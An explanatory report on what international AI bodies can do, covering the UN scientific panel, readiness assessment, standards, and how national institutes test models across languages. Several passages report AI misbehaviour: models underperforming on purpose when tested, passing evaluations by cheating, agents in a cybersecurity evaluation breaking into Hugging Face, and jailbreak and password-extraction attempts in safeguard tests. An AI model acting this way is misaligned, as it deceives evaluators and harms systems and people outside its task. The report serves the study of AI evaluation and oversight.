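# What an international AI body could do: assessing capabilities, helping states implement standards, and building capacity

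## The three functions and the bodies that perform them today

An international AI body is an organisation, panel or network that helps govern artificial intelligence for many states at once. It may be new or an older institution that has taken on AI. Such a body could write and enforce rules. It could also do three things that are useful whoever writes the rules: assess what AI systems can do, help governments implement agreed norms, and build skills and institutions in countries that are short of them. International organisations have done comparable work for decades in aviation, finance, health and nuclear energy. In AI, most of this work is only a few years old, and some of it is still a proposal.

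A hypothetical country has no AI law and only a few dozen AI specialists, most of them at one university and two banks. Its hospitals, schools and tax office still use AI models every day, which foreign companies built and run from abroad. The health minister wants to know whether the AI assistant that nurses consult gives sound answers in the national language. The police have read that the newest models can help criminals break into computer networks, but no government employee can check this.

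This country would want capability assessment to provide an account of the models from someone who is not selling them, early and clear enough for a minister to act on. Implementation support would have to be more hands-on. The country's diplomats have signed several international statements on AI, and someone now has to work with the parliamentary drafters and the telecoms regulator to decide which commitments need a statute and write one that local courts and inspectors can apply. Capacity building would mean trained people, data in the national language, some computing power, and a regulator that can still do its job after the foreign experts leave.

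Governments seem to feel the lack of capacity most. IT-Online (2026) reported that the UN's consultations in the first half of 2026 drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to put capacity building first. Most other groups put safety first.

Two of these terms overlap with a third, technical assistance, which means the advice, drafting, training or equipment that an outside body supplies to a government. Implementation support is usually technical assistance aimed at putting an international norm into practice. Capacity building means lastingly improving what a country's people and institutions can do for themselves. A country receives technical assistance when a consultant writes its AI statute, and it has gained capacity if the ministry can amend that statute five years later without the consultant.

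### Assessing AI systems and assessing countries

People use "capability assessment" for two different exercises. Properly, it means finding out what AI systems can do, including harmful things, by reviewing published evidence or testing models directly. (A structured test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards is an evaluation.) But people also use the term for studies of whether a country has the skills, infrastructure, laws and institutions to use and govern AI. "Readiness assessment" is a clearer name for these studies, and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, calls its own method the Readiness Assessment Methodology.

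The case for international work differs between assessing models and assessing countries' readiness. If testers find that a model can write working malware, the finding matters wherever people can access the model, so one good assessment can serve nearly two hundred governments. A readiness assessment of Laos is of little use to Paraguay, but an international body can share the method and perhaps its experience of using it elsewhere.

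The imagined country would soon reach the limit of what it can save on model testing, though. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI has found substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, and that in some of them users can get round a model's safety protections more easily. So a reassuring result in English does not answer the health minister's question. Somebody has to build tests with native speakers and run them, which takes local skill, so this country already depends on capacity building to assess AI systems.

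### Eight functions and seven models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to list what international institutions for AI might do. Several of its eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such institutions would presumably oversee. The paper lists eight functions in two groups.

Four functions concern research and the spread of technology: conducting or supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time), and distributing it and enabling access to it. The other four concern rule-making and enforcement: setting safety norms and standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power, data and the models themselves.

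Help with laws and help with technology therefore fall on opposite sides of the list. Ho and colleagues define access to include using education, infrastructure and support for local firms to raise a country's absorptive capacity, which is its ability to put outside money, technology and advice to use. They also scored each function against a set of aims. Implementation support gets a "yes" for harmonising regulation and for safe development and use, and a "no" for spreading beneficial technology. Access gets a "yes" for spreading beneficial technology, a "no" for harmonising regulation and a "maybe" for safe development and use.

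That "no" for implementation support looks too strict, because the paper itself says future regulations may keep powerful AI out of jurisdictions that govern it badly. If they do, a country that gets help to meet the standard also gets the technology.

Implementation support sits between standard-setting and compliance monitoring and is hard to separate from either. Ho and colleagues suggest that money and technical help may persuade states to join a regime. Monitoring may work against this support, since a ministry that expects an inspection has a reason to tell its adviser less. Widening access to AI conflicts more openly with controlling its inputs. The existing example of input control in 2023 was the American, Japanese and Dutch export restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. An institution that distributes highly capable models also has to avoid spreading dangerous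 ones, and Ho and colleagues were unsure that it could.

Capability assessment comes up under several of the eight but has no entry of its own. It is part of safety research, which includes evaluating dangerous characteristics, and it informs consensus building. It is also part of compliance monitoring, where audits and evaluations lead to certificates or licences. The same test may go very differently in each setting. For example, a company might well open a model to researchers but be much more guarded with an inspector who can withhold a licence.

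In 2023, Ho and colleagues saw early standard-setting but "little in the way of implementation support, oversight or certification". They were also cautious about how much access to AI models could help poorer societies, because these societies face much deeper obstacles that would cost a great deal to remove.

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions by the kind of organisation they would create. Its seven models are scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, international joint research, and distribution of benefits or access. Capability assessment fits most easily under scientific consensus, and capacity building under distribution of benefits. Implementation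 support has no model of its own, but it appears in proposals filed under other models. For example, a 2023 proposal by Mulgan and others for a Global AI Observatory, which the review files under scientific consensus, would also offer governments model laws and help with legislation.

The review counts formal organisations, treaty secretariats and loose groupings such as the G7 as institutions, and a sensible definition of an international AI body has to be about as broad. The review also treats founding new institutions as one of several approaches. States can instead extend existing norms to AI or adapt existing organisations, and the review finds that current trends in world politics often push them towards these options.

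### Treaties, soft law and technical standards

How an adviser can help the imagined country depends on the international AI norm the country is implementing, which may be a treaty, soft law or a technical standard.

A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, binds the states that ratify it, which must then bring their domestic law and practice into line with it. Soft law covers declarations, principles and recommendations that create no legal duty, such as the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, or UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. These norms are looser and harder to enforce than binding law, but *International AI Institutions* points out that they can still carry force.

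A technical standard specifies in detail how to build, manage or measure something. It usually comes from a specialist organisation: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or the UN's telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Standards are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a customer requires them, after which they may constrain a company more than any declaration does.

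*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) is the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group formed in October 2023. It counts 27 UN instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 UN documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. A lawyer in the imagined country's education ministry who wanted a binding obligation concerning homework chatbots would therefore have to derive it from a more general treaty, such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

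Few people close to the process expect a global AI treaty soon. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, told a Geneva panel in July 2026 that genuinely binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that his colleague Bilel Jamoussi argued that standards are the most practical entry point for cooperation. ITU makes standards itself, which is a reason to give Jamoussi's argument slightly less weight, but not a reason to doubt Lamanauskas's forecast.

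In Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue the request.

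The number of AI standards from ITU, ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by June 2024. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that these organisations had no common language and no agreed definitions even for "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". The drafters also have interests of their own. Stokel-Walker describes how a state-backed Chinese academy leads the effort to turn ITU's 2025 standard for benchmarking AI models into a working test system. The imagined country's government therefore has to choose among many texts before its adviser can translate one into domestic law, and the choice is partly political.

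### The gaps the UN counted in 2024

The advisory body concluded that international AI governance had gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. To assess representation, it looked at seven initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven, while 118 countries were party to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but no Western states.

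The figure excludes UN texts, including UNESCO's Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions, and it counts endorsements, which are a poor measure of how much influence a country had. Several of the initiatives also allow countries to join later. But a state that signs the OECD principles years after their adoption did not help write them, and most of the countries likely to need implementation support are in that position.

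The imagined country would also face coordination problems every week. UN agencies deal with governments through specialised ministries: UNESCO through those for education, science and culture, ITU through telecommunications, and the International Labour Organization through labour. Each agency has its own AI documents, and the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that none had a mandate to cover AI as a whole. There was also no global mechanism for standards organisations or capacity-building programmes to coordinate with each other.

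The advisory body treated both a lack of follow-through on commitments and a lack of skills and infrastructure as implementation problems. They are better kept apart because a country can have one without the other. Many well-equipped governments, for example, sign declarations and do nothing further. The body named peer pressure and learning between states as ways to improve follow-through. On skills and infrastructure, it judged that the few international assistance programmes were "under-networked and under-resourced".

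The advisory body made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI, to report each year on capabilities, opportunities and risks;
- a twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments and other parties;
- an AI standards exchange, with a register of definitions and applicable standards;
- a network of capacity development centres;
- a global fund for AI;
- a global framework for AI training data;
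- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

None of the seven has the main task of helping governments write and administer AI laws. The closest is the capacity network, whose purposes include training public officials in AI governance. The advisory body also left aside the harder functions of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Those it consulted had said that nobody had yet made the case for these functions and that treaty obligations would have to come first.

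### Who does what at the end of 2026

Several of the recommendations have since been acted on. The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, and both are now running, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Member institutions from 19 countries and organisations formed the capacity network in July 2026, one of them reports in Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). The fund was still at the recommendation stage that month, to judge by The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

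The Dialogue addresses the representation gap most directly. Delegations from 163 countries came to its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, whereas only 75 UN members had been party to at least one of the seven initiatives in the 2024 count. But attending a meeting commits a government to less than endorsing a text does, and the results were modest. The co-chairs recorded a shared view that countries need "capacity, not access alone", as the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts it, but opinions still differed on the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance. The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task, because its co-chairs must hold consultations to agree common understandings on priority areas in time for a UN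 review that September.

Outside the UN, national AI institutes have been comparing their testing methods, most recently in Seoul (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Another group of states has agreed to found a body with its seat in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

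| Body | Nearest function | What it does | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Capability assessment | Reviews evidence on AI for all governments | Center on International Cooperation, Nov 2026 |
| Network of national AI institutes | Capability assessment | Ten members work out shared methods for testing models | AISI, July 2026 |
| UNESCO | Readiness assessment, implementation support | Offers states a readiness method tied to its ethics Recommendation | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024 |
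| ITU | Technical standards | Publishes AI standards, including one for benchmarking models | Stokel-Walker, July 2026 |
| ISO and IEC | Technical standards | Publish voluntary AI standards | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024 |
| OECD | Soft law | Maintains its AI Principles | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024 |
| Council of Europe | Treaty-making | Drew up a framework convention on AI | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024 |
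| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Political discussion | Brings all UN members together; next session May 2027 | Center on International Cooperation, Nov 2026 |
| UN Development Programme | Capacity building | Supports national capacity for development | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024 |
| AI capacity network | Capacity building | Links national centres; plans courses and open computing and data | Fudan University, July 2026 |
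| Global Fund for AI | Finance | Not yet in existence when last reported | The Eastleigh Voice, July 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | General cooperation | Founding agreement signed; seat in Shanghai | Xinhua, July 2026 |

UNESCO is the most relevant entry for the imagined country's parliamentary drafters, because its readiness method is meant to help states carry out its Recommendation. UNESCO would give them an assessment of the country's readiness and a set of ethical principles. They would still need help turning the principles into offences, powers and budgets, and no organisation in the table does that as its main job.

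## Reporting to governments on what AI systems can do

The health minister of the imagined country can learn a lot about AI models without a testing laboratory. Companies, universities and a few governments regularly publish test results. A group of experts can read these results, judge which ones are trustworthy, and write a single summary of the evidence for all governments. This kind of assessment costs far less than testing models directly, but the experts can only review what others have chosen to measure and publish.

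The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) reports to all UN members on what AI systems can do. The UN's advisory body recommended creating it in 2024, and the Panel published its first report in July 2026.

### How the Panel produces a report

The UN General Assembly set the Panel's mandate in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution provides for one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and lets the Panel issue thematic briefs in between. The Panel synthesises existing research rather than running its own tests, and military AI is outside its remit. Its reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Panel may therefore tell governments that current tests can miss an ability that a model hides, but it should not tell them to license models.

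The first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), sometimes went beyond reporting into policy advice. It states that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and it calls a UN-based platform a promising place for developers, governments and scientists to talk. Both ideas may well be sensible, but the second is awkward coming from a UN panel.

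The UN held an open call for experts in the autumn of 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's question-and-answer page on the Panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. The resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation and excludes UN employees. Members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries.

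The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the Assembly approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing links to a state-owned bank. Two Americans still serve on the Panel, but their government voted against it, and the United States hosts 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, by the Panel's own figures.

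The Panel's members first met on 3 March 2026 and had about three months to write. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and their reference list has 386 items. The report shows signs of haste. Its summary describes over 60% of jobs in 2018 as new compared with 1945, while the body gives roughly 60% for the United States alone, compared with 1940. The summary also describes a 1,000% rise in monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser, but the increase from 20 or 30 fixes to 423 is at least 1,300%. Neither error would seriously mislead a minister. Outside reviewers would probably have caught both, but the Panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after this report.

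The members also had to agree on a text. In February, Britain's delegate urged them to settle how they would use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the rules. The July report describes its contents as a "broad consensus", and members are not expected to endorse every point. Readers therefore cannot tell which findings all 40 members accept and which only a majority accepts.

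The report is better at showing where studies disagree. On jobs, for example, it cites both a relative fall in employment of about 15% among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect, and it leaves the question open.

No government or UN office has to approve the Panel's findings. The United Nations (2026) released the Panel's report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva, so delegations had little time to read it or consult their ministries. The first comprehensive report will follow in 2027. The Panel presents each annual report at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs can discuss its work with the General Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution does not oblige any state to respond.

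### What the first report found

The Panel's central finding on AI capabilities is that they are advancing faster than the ability to measure them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Once several models score close to 100% on a test, it no longer shows which of them is more capable.

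Scores can also be too high or too low. If a model's training data included the answers to a public test, the model may have memorised them, which would inflate its score. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, with or without instructions from a person to do so. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks them.

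AI agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision, are even harder to assess. Testing the model alone leaves out the tools, users and other agents it will interact with, and the Panel concludes that evaluators should test the whole system. Tests that let an agent act in a realistic environment come closer to this, but they cost more to build than a question-and-answer test, and few organisations have invested enough to create them.

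Developers also hold much of the evidence. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine against a common standard.

The United Nations report adds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. It gives no count, so "most" is the Panel's judgement, but a plausible one, because computing power and evaluation skills are concentrated in the few places where the models are built.

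The health minister may find a short passage on Tigrinya most useful. Seven to nine million people speak the language in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation to or from Tigrinya has mistranslated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". The Panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use until someone has adapted and tested them for the local language and setting.

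### How quickly the findings go out of date

Published scores can go out of date within months, as happened with FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning. The July report gives the best score as 88%, up from 19% in January 2025. Its chart stops in the spring of 2026, so the figure was a couple of months old when published. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) reports that models had reached 94% by September. If the two figures cover the same set of problems, the share that models could not solve halved, from 12% to 6%, in about five months.

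No minister would change a policy because a score rose from 88% to 94%. The larger problem is that AI systems already answered almost all the test's questions correctly, so it could barely measure further progress in mathematics. A government that followed only this score might mistake the test's limits for a slowdown in progress.

The report's account of AI agents went out of date faster. On 1 July, its main examples of AI systems violating safety instructions came from laboratory settings. That month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

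The Panel responded with its first thematic brief, released on 21 September. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's argument that humans could lose control of an AI system if it has a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that lets it do so. The Panel found all three in this incident. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

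Two months is fast for an international body. But the UN also describes the Panel as an early-warning system, and this brief came after METR had published its investigation. The Panel was explaining to governments what a known event meant. That is useful, but a hospital that needs to know about a new kind of attack should get its warnings from a faster source.

Publishing the brief quickly also meant that it got less review. The Panel issued it as an "advance unedited version", and thematic briefs in general get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The test scores from July were out of date by December, but the reasons why such scores mislead still held. The Panel could keep the slow, careful review for those reasons and publish the scores in a table that it updates every month, with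 a date beside each figure.

### Three other ways to organise an assessment

The report most similar to the Panel's is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its first edition came out in May 2024. An advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN oversaw the work, according to the UK government (2024). Two older models come from environmental policy: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the expert panels that serve the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer.

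| Assessment | Scope | What governments do | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel on AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Appoint the members, but do not approve the text | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| International AI Safety Report | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI | Nominate members of an advisory panel | Editions in 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| IPCC | Climate change | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary line by line | Every six to seven years |
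| Ozone panels | Ozone depletion, its effects, and technical and economic options | Convene the panels and set their terms of reference | At least every four years |

The two AI reports overlap a good deal, so their agreement is weaker evidence for a government than agreement between two independent reports would be. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, is the first-named author of the 2026 safety report and also co-chairs the Panel. The Panel's July report cites the safety report for some of its main points, including the one about developers' control over safety evidence.

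The Panel covers subjects that a report on the safety of advanced AI has less reason to discuss, such as farming, schools, children's rights and neglected languages. Its members come from a wide range of countries, including Burkina Faso, Uganda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. It also has a formal mandate from the General Assembly, whereas the safety report's advisory panel began with the countries that Britain had invited to a summit.

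The IPCC gives governments much more control. Scientists write the full report, but government delegates must agree on the wording of the summary for policymakers, line by line. This makes it hard for a government to dismiss a sentence that its own delegate accepted. But the process is slow, and delegates bargain over awkward findings. Tony Oweke's Council on Foreign Relations article notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

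Line-by-line approval by governments would probably ruin an AI assessment. On a six- or seven-year cycle, a report begun when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would still be unfinished. Any government with a large AI industry could also hold up sentences about its own companies. But no government has endorsed any of the Panel's report, so any government can ignore it with little consequence.

Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says this was deliberate. His side wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative and governance guidance, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

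The ozone treaty offers a middle course. Under Article 6, the parties regularly assess whether their controls on ozone-depleting chemicals are adequate. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts and decide the panels' composition and terms of reference. Governments therefore set the questions that the experts answer, and they receive the panels' conclusions when they have a decision to make.

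The UN could fairly easily copy the first half of this arrangement. In its July report, the Panel offered to take on new tasks set by member states. For instance, a group of health ministries could ask which AI assistants have been tested in their languages and how well they performed. The second half is harder to copy because there is no AI treaty with controls that could be tightened or relaxed in response to the answers. For now, the closest equivalent to such a decision is the set of common understandings that states must negotiate for the UN's 2027 review.

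### Whether assessments change policy

Oweke argues that climate and biodiversity assessments have helped to spur collective action when they balanced scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The ozone record fits this view, since the parties tightened their controls several times after the panels began reporting. But chemical companies were developing substitutes in the same years, which made tighter controls easier to accept, so it is unclear from the timing how much the reports contributed.

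It is also hard to tell whether the Panel has influenced governments or the reverse. The Panel's July report argued that the divide between countries concerns capacity as well as access to AI, and within days the co-chairs of the Geneva Dialogue recorded the same view. The report may have influenced them. But governments may have persuaded the Panel, since they had already put capacity building first in the UN's consultations earlier that year, and China's delegate had urged the Panel in February to treat it as a core issue.

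Better evidence that assessments influence governments would come from a case where an assessment contradicted what a government believed and the government then changed course. Researchers could compare its draft laws or negotiating positions from before and after the report, and ask officials what they had read. They would still have to rule out lobbying, elections and news events as causes of the change. Counting citations in speeches would be much easier, but politicians often cite reports that support decisions they have already made.

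### Political objections and dependence on developers

Several critics doubt that the Panel can be as non-political as it claims. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is itself political. McNeil points out that the Panel worries about a few companies' power while encouraging wider adoption of AI, which would bring those companies more customers. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. Salvaggio fears that laws based on this definition will leave them out too.

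The thematic brief on the Hugging Face break-in drew a similar complaint. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about the model. They would have given more weight to corporate liability.

The Panel has a partial answer to each of these critics. The July report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, as Salvaggio acknowledges. In the UN's summary of the brief, the immediate lesson is that cybersecurity was neglected, although the agents' own goals are the more serious concern. Tucker and colleagues are right about the emphasis, but after such an incident a government will want to know both who should pay and whether the same thing could happen at a more careful company. Liability law can settle the first question. The second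 depends on how training shapes the agents, which is a proper subject for a scientific panel.

McNeil's point is harder to answer, because no panel can cover everything and any selection favours someone's priorities. If governments and others submitted questions in public, readers could at least see whose priorities the Panel had followed.

Conflicts of interest are a more concrete worry. Four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges that the Panel also has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed.

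The UN's main safeguard is disclosure. Resolution 79/325 requires donations to the Panel to be public, and the July report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors. Members must also declare their financial, professional and personal interests, but the resolution does not require these declarations to be public. If the UN published them, outsiders could judge allegations like Ahmed's for themselves.

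The Panel would still depend on developers' data even if none of its members had conflicts of interest. The July report's section on cyberattacks describes how an AI model from Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Panel cites Anthropic's own account of the programme behind such discoveries. The Firefox figures come from Mozilla, which makes the browser and had used the model itself. Mozilla is a helpful second source, but it could provide this evidence only because Anthropic had given it access to the model.

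The Panel acknowledges this problem, but its mandate gives it no power to demand data from a company or examine a model. Better evidence has to come from testers who have their own access.

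## Testing AI models across countries

A government that doesn't want to rely only on AI companies' own test results needs someone to run tests for it. Britain has had an institute for this since 2023, and it now belongs to a network of ten such bodies. An international body could make this testing available to many more governments, but only if tests in different places give comparable results. They often do not, and following one evaluation from start to finish shows why.

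### From a question to a judgement about risk

The police in the imagined country want to know whether a new AI model could help a criminal with little training break into a hospital's network. An evaluator has to turn this question into something measurable, such as how often the model can find and exploit a weakness in an unfamiliar computer system. The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice* in July 2026. It advises evaluators to define the ability precisely before choosing any tasks, and to state what the test leaves out.

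The evaluator then needs access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. With a closed model, the evaluator sends requests to the company's servers, and the company controls which version responds and which safeguards are on. Tests with safeguards on show what an ordinary user can get, while tests with them off show what someone who bypassed them could get. The evaluator should also record whose servers ran the model, because some hosts compress models or limit the length of inputs, which can make the same model less capable.

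Most evaluators take their tasks from public collections. A typical hacking task hides a short code in a computer system, and the model passes if it finds the code. Public tasks are cheap and let evaluators compare a model's results with earlier ones, but the model may have seen the answers in training.

The evaluator also writes the prompt (the instructions to the model) and decides which tools the model may use. A poor prompt can make a model look less capable than it is, so evaluators try out different prompts and settings, which they call elicitation. But if they do this on the same tasks that produce the final score, the score will be too high. The network suggests using two to five tasks for a first look, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

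Models' answers vary partly at random, so the evaluator should run each task several times. A simple program can check whether the model found a hidden code, but not whether its advice to a nurse is sound. People can judge the advice, but slowly, so evaluators often have a second AI model grade the answers and compare a sample of its grades with human ones. They then report the score with a margin of error. They should also read some transcripts, since models sometimes pass by cheating, for example by finding a solution file left on the test computer.

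Suppose the model passes 60% of the hacking tasks. The chance that an attack on the hospital would succeed could be higher or lower. To estimate it, the police would also need to know how well criminals do without the model, how closely the tasks resemble a hospital network, and whether the safeguards would hold. The network's guidance leaves out studies of how much a model adds to what people can already do with an internet search, as well as the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who followed it perfectly would have only part of an answer for the police.

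### How two laboratories can report different pass rates

Suppose two laboratories, North and South, give the same model the same 200 hacking tasks. The model always solves 120, never solves 40, and solves each of the remaining 40 on one attempt in five.

North allows one attempt per task, so it should see the model solve about 128 tasks, counting the 120 certain ones and 8 of the 40 uncertain ones. But North also limits the length of the model's working, which cuts off ten correct solutions, and its grading program misreads six more. South makes neither mistake, and it allows ten attempts per task and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance of failing an uncertain task ten times in a row is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%, so South should see the model solve about 36 of the 40.

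| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model always solves | 120 | 120 |
| Uncertain tasks solved (of 40) | 8 | 36 |
| Correct solutions lost through errors | 16 | 0 |
| Tasks reported as solved | 112 | 156 |
| Pass rate | 56% | 78% |

North's mistakes account for eight of the 22 percentage points between them. Fixing these would bring North's figure to 64%, and the remaining 14 points would come from a legitimate choice about how many attempts to allow. South's figure is more useful to the police, since a criminal can keep trying. For the health minister, one attempt is more realistic, because a busy nurse will probably ask only once.

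Chance also affects the score. A single run on 200 tasks has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, if the tasks are a fair sample of similar tasks. If North tested another model and it scored 60% instead of 64%, North could not tell which model was better.

### What three joint exercises found

The network's members have tested models together three times. The models are now old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but the problems the testers ran into are still relevant.

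| Date | Who took part | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Singapore, UK and US ran the tests, with advice from other members | Llama 3.1 405B | Public tests of arithmetic, reading and general knowledge, the last in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts |
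| July 2025 | The same nine | Four unnamed models, two for each set of tasks | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a 2024 exercise in which teams from several countries tested a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Singapore's testers first got 89.9%, while the Americans got 96.4% and the British 94.8%. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found that they had set different length limits and extracted the final answers differently. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

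On a reading test, the three scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, though no one had made a mistake. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions. The scores differed this much even though the tasks were easy and the government teams were well staffed and met every week. A government should not read much into a five-point gap between two laboratories' scores if the laboratories have not compared their code and logs.

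The February 2025 exercise tested safeguards in different languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. But on privacy, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

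The average figures partly hide how often the automated grader missed harmful responses. In one set of 400 Japanese responses, it agreed with people on acceptability 90% of the time, but it passed 40 of the 81 responses that people had judged unacceptable. It never rejected a response that people had accepted. Often the tested model had begun with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway. In a French example, a model said that it couldn't reveal a password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012". The password was "Delta012", but the grader ruled that the attack had failed.

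Human grading also had problems. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. The annotators could also see the automated verdicts, which may have influenced them. In the July exercise, the organisers kept these verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation was not enough. Machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly produced Mandarin. The Canadian team also had to decide whose law and customs to apply, and judged the Cantonese responses from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. That choice made some of the requests meant to test malicious use invalid.

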